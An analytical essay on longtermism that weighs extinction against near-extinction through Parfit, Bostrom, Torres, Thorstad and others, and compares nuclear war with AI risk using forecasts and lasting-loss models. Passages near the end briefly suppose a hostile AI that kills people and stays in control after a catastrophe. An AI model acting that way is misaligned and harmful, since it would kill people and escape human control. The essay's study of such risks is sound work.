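People who agree about how likely each disaster is can still rank them differently, because they disagree about how much worse it would be for everyone to die than for nearly everyone. Most of the argument goes back to a passage near the end of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Parfit thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, which psychologists have since tested. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

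Derek Parfit thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people than between that war and one that kills everyone. If only people now alive count, that majority is right. In a world of eight billion, the first war kills 7.92 billion people and killing the rest adds 80 million, so the first loss is 99 times as large as the second.

Parfit's argument was about how much of history may lie ahead. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would take up less than a second. A war that left no survivors would end this history instead of only interrupting it.

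Future lives quickly dominate the comparison once they are counted. A stable population of eight billion people who each live for 80 years would have about 100 million births a year. Over a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species, that comes to 100 trillion people. If the survivors of the first war would rebuild, and the second war would prevent all of those lives, the second step is more than 12,000 times as large as the first.

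This makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is, because the first war would prevent births too. If the 80 million survivors grew back to eight billion at a steady rate over 500 years, about 39 billion fewer people would be born in that time, and the second step would be about 2,100 times as large as the first. The second step would still be larger if humanity could otherwise expect to last more than about 860 years. So someone who counts future lives in full can agree with Parfit without believing that humanity will last billions of years or settle other planets.

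Matthew Rendall, in a paper on population ethics, cites a much higher estimate, that killing everyone would be "something like a million times worse" than killing 99% of people. That ratio requires about eight quadrillion future lives, or nearly 80 million years of births at the present population.

Parfit expected two very different groups to share his view. Classical utilitarians would mourn the lost happiness. The second group, which cares little about total happiness, would mourn the lost chance to achieve more of what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. Counting future lives captures only the first group's concern. The second group could agree with Parfit even if few people were ever going to live, but they would also have to count what is lost in a war that kills 99% of people, since it would kill most of those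 who know any physics or can play the cello.

### Bostrom's rule and what it assumes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the comparison into a rule of thumb called "maxipok". Under this rule, as Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* explains, anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom had argued earlier that for utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare and aren't averse to risk, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

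Getting from Parfit's comparison to this rule requires two assumptions. The first is that future lives count in full, so that a happy life that never begins is as great a loss as a happy life cut short. The second is that the future will be good on balance. Suppose it has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being equally bad. Its expected value is then a fifth of what it would be if a good future were certain. If the chance of a good future is 50%, the expected value is zero, and below 50% the same reasoning would make extinction preferable to survival.

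The rule also depends on survivors recovering. Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity*, wrote that it was hard to think of a plausible collapse that people survive but can never rebuild from. If he is wrong, a war that kills 99% of people is much closer in badness to one that kills everyone.

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, identify a further assumption, which they call Dichotomy, that possible futures cluster at two extremes, so the only thing worth influencing is which cluster the world ends up in. Forethought's newsletter version of the paper gives an example in which a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but would lock in authoritarian control that makes all later civilisation 5% less valuable. Without the government, the expected value of the future is 99% of what it could be, and with it, 95%. Maxipok still favours the government,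 unless a 5% loss counts as an existential catastrophe. MacAskill is a longtermist, and he and Assadi are arguing about the far future, not on behalf of the victims of smaller disasters. If they are right, an event that nobody would call existential can still matter a good deal to that future.

Counting future lives in full has an awkward consequence, which Parfit worked out in the same book. In world A, everyone is very well off. A second world, A+, doubles the population by adding people who are less well off but still have lives worth living. The added people harm nobody, and neither group knows that the other exists. It is hard to believe that A+ is worse than A, since that would mean it was bad that the added people ever lived. In a third world, B, the better-off half of A+ has lost something and the worse-off half has gained more, so that everyone is equal. B seems better than A+. If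 so, B can't be worse than A, even though everyone in B is worse off than anyone in A.

Parfit called this the Mere Addition Paradox. Someone who thinks that every extra good life makes the world better has to conclude that B is better than A. If they keep repeating the argument, they eventually have to say that the best world of all is one with an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion.

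The objection doesn't refute the claim that extinction is worse in kind. A person can deny that a trillion people are better than a billion and still think that a billion are much better than none. But they can no longer calculate how much better by multiplying lives, which is how writers in this debate get most of their very large numbers.

### "A giant massacre for man"

Émile Torres, a philosopher who published the essays discussed here as Phil Torres, once wrote a book defending longtermism. By 2021 Torres considered longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today", in a passage quoted at the start of the discussion thread *mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life* (2021).

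Two passages from Bostrom are central to the case. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he listed disasters including both world wars, the Black Death, smallpox and AIDS, and wrote that in the big picture "even the worst of these catastrophes are mere ripples". In *The Future of Humanity*, he described a collapse of civilisation from which people recover as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres quotes both passages in the essay excerpted in The Living Library's *Against longtermism*.

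A second essay by Torres, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, accuses longtermists of trivialising past atrocities, including the Holocaust, and of giving themselves a "moral excuse" to dismiss comparable ones in future. An official who believed that a genocide matters little compared with the size of the future could let one happen, or order one, in return for a slightly better chance that humanity survives. Torres borrows an example from the mathematician Olle Häggström, himself sympathetic to longtermism, in which such reasoning favours a nuclear attack on Germany.

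Avital Balwit, who then worked at the Oxford institute that Bostrom ran, replied in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* that Torres had quoted selectively. Right after the sentence about the massacre, Bostrom calls an existential catastrophe different in kind from a collapse of civilisation, but adds that "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". Balwit also points out that Torres quoted the line about priorities one to four without its opening words, which limit it to standard utilitarians. She says Bostrom isn't even a consequentialist, someone who judges acts only by their results.

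Bostrom's other writing supports her on this. Shortly before the "ripples" passage, he says that calling a disaster endurable doesn't make it acceptable, and that a world war or a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years would be "extremely horrible". He also classes a genocide that wipes out a people as terminal for that people. In the interview in Little Green Footballs' *We're Underestimating the Risk of Human Extinction*, he argues that existential risk should come first if "you have that moral point of view". Torres's account of what Bostrom wrote is therefore unfair.

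Torres answers in *A Harmful Idea* that the phrase "unimaginably bad" has almost no influence on Bostrom's thinking, while "existential risk" and maxipok have a great deal, and that the criticism was always of the view rather than of Bostrom himself. This seems right. If 100 trillion future lives are at stake, as before, the roughly 75 million deaths of the Second World War matter less than a one-in-a-million change in the chance of extinction. Bostrom didn't write that, but anyone who accepts his premises and has no other moral commitments to set against them has to accept it.

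Balwit replies that a massacre doesn't become less terrible because something else is worse, and that nobody would call a campaigner against genocide heartless for neglecting murders in their own town. That answers the charge of callousness fairly well, but it doesn't help victims competing for a limited budget, because the relative weight given to each harm decides who gets the money. To this she answers that longtermists are deciding where a little extra money would do the most good, not how the whole world should spend its resources. This defence is reasonable while few people follow their advice, but it gets weaker as they become more influential.

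Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a later article about a wider group of ideas that Torres attacks, argues that Torres rarely separates what people believe from the premises of their conversations. Its example is an effective altruist who worries about AI but has no interest in transhumanism, the project of using technology to change human nature.

The "ripples" passage has a problem besides its tone. Bostrom claims that the disasters on his list haven't determined the long-term fate of the species, but he then names the first atomic explosion as the first existential risk that humans created, and the Cold War's nuclear arsenals as a much greater one. The United States built the first bomb because of the Second World War, so one of his "ripples" led directly to the kind of danger he was writing about. A longtermist therefore has good reason to care about world wars for their consequences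 as well as their victims.

Some longtermists concede that much of the criticism of Bostrom's early work is fair, but reply that the argument for reducing existential risk doesn't need his stranger assumptions, such as the 10⁵⁸ simulated minds that Torres mocks. Trillions of people could live on Earth if humanity lasts only as long as other mammal species do. They say the argument doesn't need one-in-a-million probabilities either, because good policies such as arms control might cut the risk by whole percentage points. This makes the position more believable, but it doesn't answer Torres's main objection, since the 100 trillion lives in the comparison with the Second World War didn't include any simulated minds.

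Balwit responds to the concern that longtermism could excuse atrocities by citing its advocates' own warnings against following expected value in every case and against doing harm for a good cause. She also describes longtermists as unusually careful people, many of whom give to charity or avoid meat, but their good character doesn't protect against others who adopt the idea later. The warnings are a better answer, though they are not part of longtermism's premises. Torres is right that the premises alone would be dangerous, but Balwit is probably right that very few people hold them without such limits.

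### Who decides what counts as humanity's potential

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had both worked on existential risk, raised a different objection in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argue that the field's leading approach, which they call techno-utopian, ties the study of human extinction to one set of values: longtermism, total utilitarianism and transhumanism. They also argue that the small group who hold those values doesn't represent the rest of humanity, whose lives are equally at stake.

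The first part of this is hard to deny. Whether a pathogen could kill everyone is a biological question, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's ethics. But identifying an existential catastrophe short of extinction requires a view about what humanity's potential is. A researcher who wants to prevent extinction but has no opinion about whether humanity should settle the galaxy has to either rely on the field's values or avoid its main term.

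Longtermists have partly responded to this. Toby Ord proposes a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would make itself safe and then decide what it wants before doing anything irreversible. Balwit says the community includes socialists and libertarians, Christians and Jews, utilitarians and people who believe in strict moral duties. Their views do vary, but all of them had already found longtermism appealing enough to join.

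The complaint about representation doesn't show that Parfit was wrong, because an unpopular argument can be sound. It matters more to how governments should use the argument. Some longtermists make the same complaint on behalf of people not yet born, who they say are the worst represented because they can't vote or protest. This is a good argument against leaving future people a ruined planet, but a weaker one against extinction, because nobody can ask possible people whether they want to exist, and those who claim to speak for them are self-appointed.

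### If the danger never passes

Torres objects to adding up the welfare of people who may never exist. The philosopher David Thorstad is willing to accept this method, but he argues in *High risk, low reward* that reducing existential risk is still worth much less than longtermists claim if the world is as dangerous as many of them believe.

In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding these up gives the expected number of further centuries:

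(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, slightly more than the 1 in 6 that Ord gives for this century, the answer is 4. If r is 0.1%, it is 999. A pessimist who imagines a billion years of history is therefore imagining a future that is almost impossible by their own estimate of the danger.

Suppose someone removes all of this century's risk but leaves later centuries as dangerous as before. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity can expect five further centuries instead of four. If it is 0.1%, humanity can expect 1,000 instead of 999. Either way the gain is one century, and removing half of this century's risk gains half a century. That would be an enormous benefit to people alive today, but far smaller than the astronomical sums in the usual argument. A reduction of fixed size is worth less in a more dangerous world. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth of a percentage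 point gains about 50 years if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only six months if it is 20%.

This changes Parfit's comparison. At ten billion births a century, there would be about 40 billion future lives over four centuries, not 100 trillion. If survivors could rebuild at once, the step from the first war to the second would still be five times as large as the step from peace to the first. But if they need 500 years, as before, and the risk stays at 20% per century throughout, the first step becomes the larger one. The first war then eliminates about 31 billion lives, counting both deaths and lost births, and killing the survivors as well eliminates only another 17 billion. The second figure is smaller because much of the future humanity could expect would have passed before the survivors had rebuilt. A consistent pessimist who counts every future life might have to agree with the majority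 against Parfit.

Thorstad looks for assumptions that would rescue the longtermist claim. If each century is better than the last, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, and the risk is 20% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is still worth only half as much as the present century. Steeper growth raises that value, but it does so far more for optimists, who think the risk is low. Without growth, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every century forever would add only five-ninths of a century's value.

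The best way to save the argument is an idea Thorstad takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan and calls the time of perils. On this view, humanity has become powerful before becoming wise, and the risk will fall steeply if people survive the next few centuries. The table shows what removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk would then be worth, measured in centuries of life at today's value.

| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
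|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 | 0.1 |

The reply therefore has to assume both that the dangerous period is short and that the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64% chance of reaching Monday and should spend heavily on improving it. The second is almost certain to die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

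Thorstad finds the reasons for expecting such a large fall in risk unconvincing. Ord hopes that humanity will grow more mature, patient and united. But several countries each contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would multiply the number of citizens whose safety their governments care about by at most twenty, far too little to produce the drop in risk that pessimists need. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more and more on safety until the danger fades. Thorstad replies that in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology, and that governments tend to underspend on safety that benefits everyone. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile AI or a deliberate pandemic that could follow them there.

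Thorstad leaves out what may be the most important route to safety for this debate. Bostrom and others have suggested that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting one capable system in charge of managing the other risks. Thorstad says in a footnote that he can't deal with this properly in a single paper. Yet many people who rank AI first believe something like it, since they expect AI to either destroy humanity or make it safe fairly soon. They therefore expect the short dangerous period that the reply requires, unlike someone who expects constant danger from nuclear weapons and pathogens and nothing special from AI.

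Uncertainty also strengthens the longtermists' case. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the most favourable case in the table, with two dangerous centuries and a risk of 0.01% per century afterwards, and a 90% chance to the least favourable. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is still worth about 16 centuries on average. The value stays low only for readers who are confident that the danger won't pass. Thorstad shows that nobody has given a good reason to think it will, but that doesn't justify being confident that it won't.

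Even with the shorter future, AI ranks above nuclear war on some forecasts. On the superforecasters' medians, nuclear war had the higher expected death toll among people now alive if a typical catastrophe kills a quarter of humanity. Counting about six billion future lives among those lost to extinction is enough to put AI ahead, if we ignore births lost after disasters with survivors. Thorstad's four centuries contain 40 billion. His argument weakens the claim that preventing extinction is vastly more important than ending poverty more than it weakens this ranking.

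### Views that reject the first premise

On several moral views, the length of the future hardly matters because people who never exist lose nothing. On a person-affecting view, for example, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is then terrible for the people it kills but not bad for the grandchildren they would have had. On this view, killing everyone instead of 99% of people adds 80 million deaths, and Parfit's ranking fails.

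Torres defends something close to this with two imaginary cases. Joey hides a bomb that will kill a million people in a thousand years. Suzy invents a technology that will prevent a million people from being born at that time. If the lost happiness is the same, a strict total utilitarian has to regard the two acts as equally bad, but most of us would consider Joey a murderer and not Suzy. Balwit instead imagines that everyone alive discovers they are sterile. She thinks this would be a tragedy beyond the disappointment of would-be parents, because nobody would be left to enjoy music or laugh at a joke.

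Both examples are persuasive, and someone could accept both, thinking that killing a person is far worse than not creating one but still minding a great deal if humanity ended. Giving future people less weight doesn't avoid Parfit's conclusion. If a possible future life counts for only a ten-thousandth of a present one, 100 trillion of them still count for ten billion, more than everyone now alive. To reject his ranking, critics have to put the weight very close to zero, expect a much shorter future, or refuse to add lives up at all.

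A weight of zero also has problems. Torres thinks it would be wrong to leave radioactive waste for whoever is alive 5,000 years from now. But a decision about nuclear power changes where people work and whom they meet, and so eventually who is born. The people living beside the waste would never have existed if we had decided differently, so it is hard to say that we made them worse off. This is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous.

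One way to avoid it is to count future people's suffering as bad, but not their absence. A future with billions of happy people and a few wretched ones would then be worse than no future, because only the wretched would count. Parfit answered a similar objection by arguing that suffering within a life worth living doesn't make the outcome worse. That answer covers happy people who sometimes suffer, but not people whose lives aren't worth living.

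Rights-based views lead to a similar ranking for a different reason. A right has to belong to someone, and a person who is never conceived has no right that extinction could violate. Torres makes the same point about contractualism, a theory associated with T. M. Scanlon that says an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. Under these views, both of Parfit's wars would be monstrous crimes, and the second would be only slightly worse than the first. These views also tend to forbid killing innocent people to improve the chance of a long future, which is the kind of killing Torres most fears longtermism could lead to. AI can still rank first under them if it is likely to kill everyone now alive.

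The egalitarian position is less clear. Many egalitarians would give priority to the people who are worst off, and so to those already hungry or likely to starve after a nuclear war. But Parfit showed that egalitarians can't simply compare the worst-off group in each outcome when the outcomes contain different people. Suppose every nation except France disappears, and life for the French becomes much worse, though still better than life used to be in the poorest country. The worst-off group is now better off than before, but it would be absurd to call the change an improvement.

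An egalitarian can also count people not yet born as equals, as Balwit does, and judge extinction far worse than every other outcome. Parfit's second group, the believers in ideal goods, included people who hope for a just world and think the greatest progress towards it lies ahead. Egalitarians reject Parfit's ranking only if they think equality matters just among people who exist or will exist whatever we do.

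Someone who gives no weight to possible people can still think the last 1% of deaths especially bad. Thorstad mentions several reasons. Extinction would leave everyone's projects unfinished and end every nation, culture and family, along with all art, science and music. These are losses to people who have lived, or to things they valued, and they would make the second war worse than its extra 80 million deaths suggest. But for the last 1% of deaths to be worse than the first 99%, these losses would have to outweigh the deaths of nearly eight billion people, which seems unlikely.

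## Could disasters that people survive do lasting damage?

Parfit's ranking treats a war that kills 99% of people as a temporary setback. If the survivors' descendants have a worse future than humanity would otherwise have had, the war also does permanent harm, and someone who cares only about the long run has a reason to prevent it. The strength of that reason depends on the lasting-loss share, the expected fraction of humanity's long-run prospects lost after a disaster with survivors. A share of zero means the disaster makes no difference to the distant future, and a share of 100% means it is as bad for that future as extinction.

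Toby Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate for nuclear war includes some risk of lasting damage short of extinction. He has said that for several hazards he assumed a collapse of civilisation was about ten times as likely as direct extinction, with a 90% chance of recovery. The 10% chance of failed recovery then adds about as much risk as direct extinction, which roughly doubles the total.

Ord's estimate for nuclear war leaves out the possibility that it could make some other existential catastrophe more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world faces a 10% existential risk this century without a great-power war and 15% with one, and that such a war has a 20% chance of happening. Preventing it would then cut existential risk by one percentage point, ten times Ord's figure for nuclear war. Nobody knows whether the actual increase from a war would be five percentage points or 0.05. 80,000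 Hours' profile of great-power war puts the existential risk from war this century between 0.05% and 2%.

### How a war could change what comes after

The researcher Carl Shulman made the case for these indirect effects in a reply to Vasco Grilo's estimate that nuclear war has a one in 170 billion chance per year of killing everyone. Shulman agreed that people shouldn't focus on nuclear war as a direct extinction risk. But he wrote that asking whether today's arsenals could cause extinction "misses most of the existential risk" from nuclear weapons, because most of that risk comes from how a war would affect other dangers.

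A war could destroy the cooperation governments need to control other global risks, including pandemics and AI. Baum, Barrett and Fitzgerald (2022), in *GCRI statement on the Russian invasion of Ukraine*, argue that the invasion set back international work on these risks even though no one had used a nuclear weapon. A nuclear war would probably do more damage, but it might also frighten governments into new agreements, much as the Second World War helped produce the United Nations.

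An all-out war could also lead to the use of other weapons. Shulman worries that a state with a secret biological programme might release its whole arsenal while the war was wrecking the hospitals and laboratories that could respond. A commenter on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* adds that swarms of drones might kill survivors in bunkers, and suggests that future versions of these weapons could together do what none could do alone. Grilo asked for evidence that a nuclear war would make a biological release more likely, but there is very little. Japan had a biological weapons programme in 1945 and didn't answer the atomic bombs with a biological attack, but it surrendered within days, and that war was very different from an all-out exchange between nuclear powers.

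The arsenals could grow as well. Shulman (2020), in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, points out that the world had over 70,000 nuclear weapons at the peak of the Cold War and could now afford far more. He puts the full cost of an intercontinental missile at $50–100 million, so the annual US military budget at the time, $700 billion, would have paid for at least 7,000.

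Survivors might also rebuild under worse governments. *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (Ruhl, 2023), charity adviser Founders Pledge's guide for donors, summarises an argument by Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Belfield thinks today's relative peace and liberalism may be better than the average result of a history like ours. If so, starting again would probably lead to something worse. Recovery might also favour militarised dictatorships. But an EA Forum writer who reviewed the arguments thought democracy would quite likely survive or return, partly because democracies might come through a collapse better than other countries. The writer still expected a rebuilt world to be somewhat less democratic than today's, on average.

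A disaster that people survive could change who holds power when very advanced AI is built, and this is the most important mechanism for a comparison with AI. In Shulman's example, a war with Russia largely destroys the NATO countries' economies and their supply of computer chips, and China dominates the world while AI is approaching human level. He thinks this would make a big difference to the chance of a permanent dictatorship. The example doesn't require a severe nuclear winter, so the dispute about soot hardly affects it. William MacAskill has similarly said that a nuclear war's largest long-run effect could plausibly be on the values of the civilisation that recovers, more than on the chance of extinction.

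Grilo replied that he wouldn't be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war causing that kind of permanent AI-backed rule were below 1 in 100 million this century. If a war that kills a tenth of humanity has a 4% chance of happening, as the superforecasters thought, his figure implies that fewer than one such war in four million would lead to such rule. That is far too confident a claim about politics after an unprecedented disaster. His other replies are better. He complains that when analysis lowers the estimate for the well-understood part of a risk, people tend to shift their concern to a part that nobody can check. He also says it would be suspicious if the best way to save people from a nuclear war were also the best way to prevent a permanent dictatorship. Someone who fears dictatorship should probably work on preventing it directly.

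In his reply, Shulman argues against very low estimates of the long-run harm from nuclear war, but he still ranks AI above it. He thinks concern for future generations favours work on AI and, to a lesser extent, on biological risks. He expects the few nuclear projects good enough to matter for the far future to look excellent when judged by the lives they would save now.

### Bigger wars

The lasting-loss share probably differs between wars. Ruhl argues that harm grows faster than the size of a war, so donors should care most about the largest ones. The Hiroshima bomb killed about 70,000 to 140,000 people, and if deaths rose in proportion, a hundred such bombs would kill 7 to 14 million. Xia and colleagues estimate that a war with a hundred bombs of about that size would kill 27 million people directly and leave 255 million without food. If everyone without food died, the total would be at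 least 20 times the proportional figure.

Some of this gap is due to the size of the cities rather than the size of the war, because many cities in India and Pakistan are far larger than Hiroshima was in 1945. Comparing scenarios within Xia and colleagues' results is fairer. Going from 100 to 250 bombs of the same power multiplies the number of people without food by 3.6, which supports Ruhl. But going from 500 to 4,400 larger warheads, nearly nine times as many, only about doubles that number, because it can't exceed the world's population.

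Ruhl expects the curve to flatten somewhere. In a very smoky sky, particles may clump together and fall out sooner, extra soot blocks little extra sunlight once the sky is dark, and attackers run out of useful targets. For the largest wars, his argument therefore depends less on deaths than on what happens to the survivors. A war may cause a nuclear winter, which may cause civilisation to collapse, perhaps permanently, and he thinks each step is more likely after a bigger war. Suppose each of the three steps has a 10% chance after a small war and a 40% chance after a large one. The chance of permanent collapse is then 0.1% for the small war and 6.4% for the large one, which is 64 times as high. Ruhl doesn't estimate these chances, and he says nobody knows how large a war has to be before the risk at each step becomes serious.

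*A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks*, an EA Forum essay, argues for preventing any nuclear war instead of preventing or preparing for the worst ones. One reason to agree is that every large nuclear war has to start with a first explosion. Another is the nuclear taboo, the widespread sense that using these weapons is unthinkable. If one bomb destroyed the taboo, even a tiny nuclear war could do great long-run damage by making later wars more likely. Ruhl doubts that one bomb would destroy it. Attempts to outlaw submarine attacks and the bombing of cities failed in the Second World War, but Syria's use of chemical weapons in the 2010s met with condemnation and some military strikes, and other countries did not follow its example. These cases suggest that the response to the first use matters a lot, but they are too few and too different from nuclear war to show what would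 happen.

### Would the survivors rebuild?

Luisa Rodriguez, an interviewer for 80,000 Hours who has studied the question in detail, argues that a collapse would probably not lead to extinction. People have survived terrible disasters before, and no disaster strikes every place equally. She also describes a "grace period" in which survivors could live on leftover supplies while they learned to support themselves. Food that would feed a million people for three days would feed a thousand for about eight years. A sudden disaster would leave full warehouses for the few who survived, but in a slow famine people would empty them before their numbers fell.

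Her argument from separation is stronger. Survivors would live in scattered groups, and whatever killed one group might spare the rest. If there were 100 groups, each with only a 10% chance of lasting, and their fates were independent, the chance of all of them failing would be about 0.003%. The figure is this low mainly because the groups' fates are treated as independent. If the groups shared a problem that had a 5% chance of killing them all, such as many years of failed harvests, the risk would be at least 5% however many groups there were.

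The Toba eruption in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago somewhat supports Rodriguez's view. It was the largest eruption of the past 2.5 million years, and scientists once thought it had nearly wiped out humanity, but more recent studies cited by Ruhl find no sign that it did. European states and cities also survived the Black Death, and Hiroshima had regained its pre-war population by the late 1950s.

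No worldwide industrial society has ever collapsed, and these cases are weak evidence about whether one would recover. Outsiders with working farms and factories helped to rebuild Hiroshima. Most medieval Europeans grew food for a living, which most people in rich countries today wouldn't know how to do. The people who lived through the Toba eruption were foragers, so they didn't depend on harvests.

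Even a good record of surviving disasters wouldn't show that people would industrialise again after one. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, so survivors would probably return to it if they lost it. But the Industrial Revolution happened only once, when coal was easy to mine and the climate was stable. Belfield thinks modern societies may have climbed a "rungless ladder", with no intermediate stage where a collapse would stop or a recovery could begin. Ladish, in *One Hundred Opinions on Nuclear War*, takes the more common view that civilisation would recover from an all-out nuclear war, though perhaps slowly.

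Grilo thinks a nuclear war is very unlikely to cause a global collapse, and that full recovery would be extremely likely if it did. He cites an estimate that the largest first strike any country could launch would destroy 65,300 square kilometres, an area smaller than Portugal and about 3.4% of the world's urban land. This is good evidence against the idea that the whole planet would be in ruins, but the flattened area is a poor measure of the damage to a society that depends on power grids, ports, fuel and international trade, as one of Grilo's reviewers told him. Grilo also points out that survivors of a nuclear war, unlike the victims of a hostile AI, would get a second chance.

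### The second attempt

If survivors rebuilt, their second chance might be worse than the first. Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, argues that writers on collapse have asked whether survivors would regain modern technology but hardly ever what would happen next. Once survivors had nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens again, they would have to get through the same dangerous period that we are in, with fewer resources.

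The online writer Arepo compares civilisation to people who live on apples from a very tall tree. They pick the lowest fruit first and build longer ladders as they go. If they lose their ladders, they have to start again with the low branches bare. The low fruit represents resources such as coal, oil, uranium and rich deposits of metal. Rodriguez and Shulman have both suggested that scrap from the old world might make rebuilding as easy as it was the first time, or easier. Arepo replies that much of the metal would corrode within about 500 years, and that recycling loses some of it each time. At a loss of 5% per cycle, about half would be gone after 13 cycles.

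In the model, r is the annual chance that a civilisation destroys itself, N is the number of years from gaining the means to do so until it is safely settled among the stars, and f is the friction, meaning how many times longer each civilisation takes than the one before. We have already survived about 80 of our N years, so our chance of success is (1 − r)^(N − 80). The next civilisation's chance is (1 − r)^(N × f), because it starts from the beginning and progresses more slowly.

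If N is 155 years, one of Arepo's three guesses, our own chance of success is 93% at an annual risk of 0.1% and 80% at 0.3%. Arepo's formula gives the third column of the table below, and the lasting-loss shares are calculated from it.

| Annual risk | Friction | Next civilisation succeeds | Lasting loss if it is the last chance | Lasting loss if people always rebuild and try again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
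| 0.1% | 1.4 | 80% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 54% | 42% | 41% |
| 0.3% | 1.4 | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| 0.3% | 4 | 16% | 81% | 81% |

With a friction of 4 and an annual risk of 0.3%, a collapse would be about four-fifths as bad as extinction. Collapses are probably also much more likely than extinction, so Arepo thinks preventing them should be almost as urgent for longtermists as preventing extinction, and perhaps more urgent. Arepo argues from the longtermist goal to a priority closer to the critics'.

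The last column weakens this conclusion when friction is low. Arepo's figures for each civilisation count only its own success, but a civilisation that fails might have successors. If people always rebuild, and each attempt takes only 1.4 times as long as the one before, they get many decent chances, and the loss from one collapse can almost disappear. At higher friction, later attempts have almost no chance of success, so they make no difference. The size of the loss therefore depends on friction, which Arepo says is extremely hard to estimate even to within a factor of ten.

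The annual risks are doubtful as well. The superforecasters' 9% chance of any catastrophe by 2100 comes to about 0.12% a year, which is close to Arepo's lowest figure. But they define a catastrophe as a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and that need not bring down civilisation. Arepo bases the highest figure, 1.6%, mostly on nuclear close calls, which means counting almost any nuclear war as a collapse.

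Michael Dickens objected in the comments that the apple tree parable only shows why rebuilding would be hard, because once people have tall ladders again, they can reach the high branches as before. Arepo accepted that the parable needed work. Given this objection, the formula holds only if scarce resources keep slowing progress after people regain modern technology. Arepo also admits that the argument is irrelevant to anyone who expects AI to arrive within about a decade and then either kill everyone or solve humanity's other problems.

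The definition of success matters too. Arepo counts only a future spread across the stars as success, and regards hundreds of millions of good years on Earth as a comparatively tiny achievement. A reader content with those years would see less loss in a delay or a poorer second attempt. The model also implies that faster technological progress could be worth some extra risk of catastrophe because it shortens the dangerous period, which many people who worry about AI would find hard to accept.

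### How much lasting loss would put nuclear war first?

The superforecasters' medians from the 2022 tournament show how large the lasting loss has to be to change the ranking. They put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.38% from AI. Subtracting these from their chances of a catastrophe, 4% and 2.13%, leaves 3.93% and 1.75% for catastrophes with survivors. If L is the lasting-loss share, the expected losses to humanity's long-run prospects are:

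Nuclear war: 0.074% + 3.93% × L

AI: 0.38% + 1.75% × L

The two are equal, at about 0.62%, when L is about 14%. AI ranks first if L is lower, and nuclear war ranks first if it is higher. The earlier calculation of expected deaths also gave 14% because it used the same formula with the share of people killed in place of L. But a catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity by definition, while its lasting effect could be close to zero.

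Most of the figures that longtermists have given imply an L below 14%. If half of Ord's 1 in 1,000 comes from failed recovery, dividing that half by the superforecasters' 3.93% gives an L of only about 1.3%. According to Arepo, MacAskill puts the chance of recovering from a severe collapse at 95% or more with today's resources, and below 90% if people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. Those chances apply only to wars severe enough to cause a collapse, so they imply a lower L for nuclear catastrophes as a whole. But they leave out worse values and a worse outcome with AI, which would raise L. If Ruhl is right about large wars, a few of them could also raise the average a lot. For example, if the largest wars have an L of 50% and the rest 1%, the average reaches 14% when the largest wars make up slightly more than a quarter of nuclear catastrophes.

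The calculation subtracts one median from another, which doesn't generally give the median difference. If three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 4% and 5%, and the chance of extinction at 0%, 3.9% and 0.5% respectively, the medians differ by 3.5 percentage points, but the median of the forecasters' own differences is 1 point. If the true figure for nuclear wars with survivors were 3% instead of 3.93%, the break-even point would rise to about 24%, and at 5% it would fall to about 9%. The choice of forecasters matters more. The AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 3% chance of extinction. Even if every catastrophe ruined the future completely, someone who accepts those numbers would have to think a nuclear catastrophe more than 12% likely to rank nuclear war first.

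L is also unlikely to be the same for AI and nuclear war. If people shut down a dangerous AI after it had killed a tenth of humanity, and were much more careful afterwards, the lasting loss might be small. If L were zero for AI, nuclear war would rank first once its L passed about 8%. But the AI might still be running after the disaster, and might stay in control. If L were 50% for AI, nuclear war would need an L of about 30% to rank first. If L is at least twice as high for AI as for nuclear war, AI ranks first whatever the values are.

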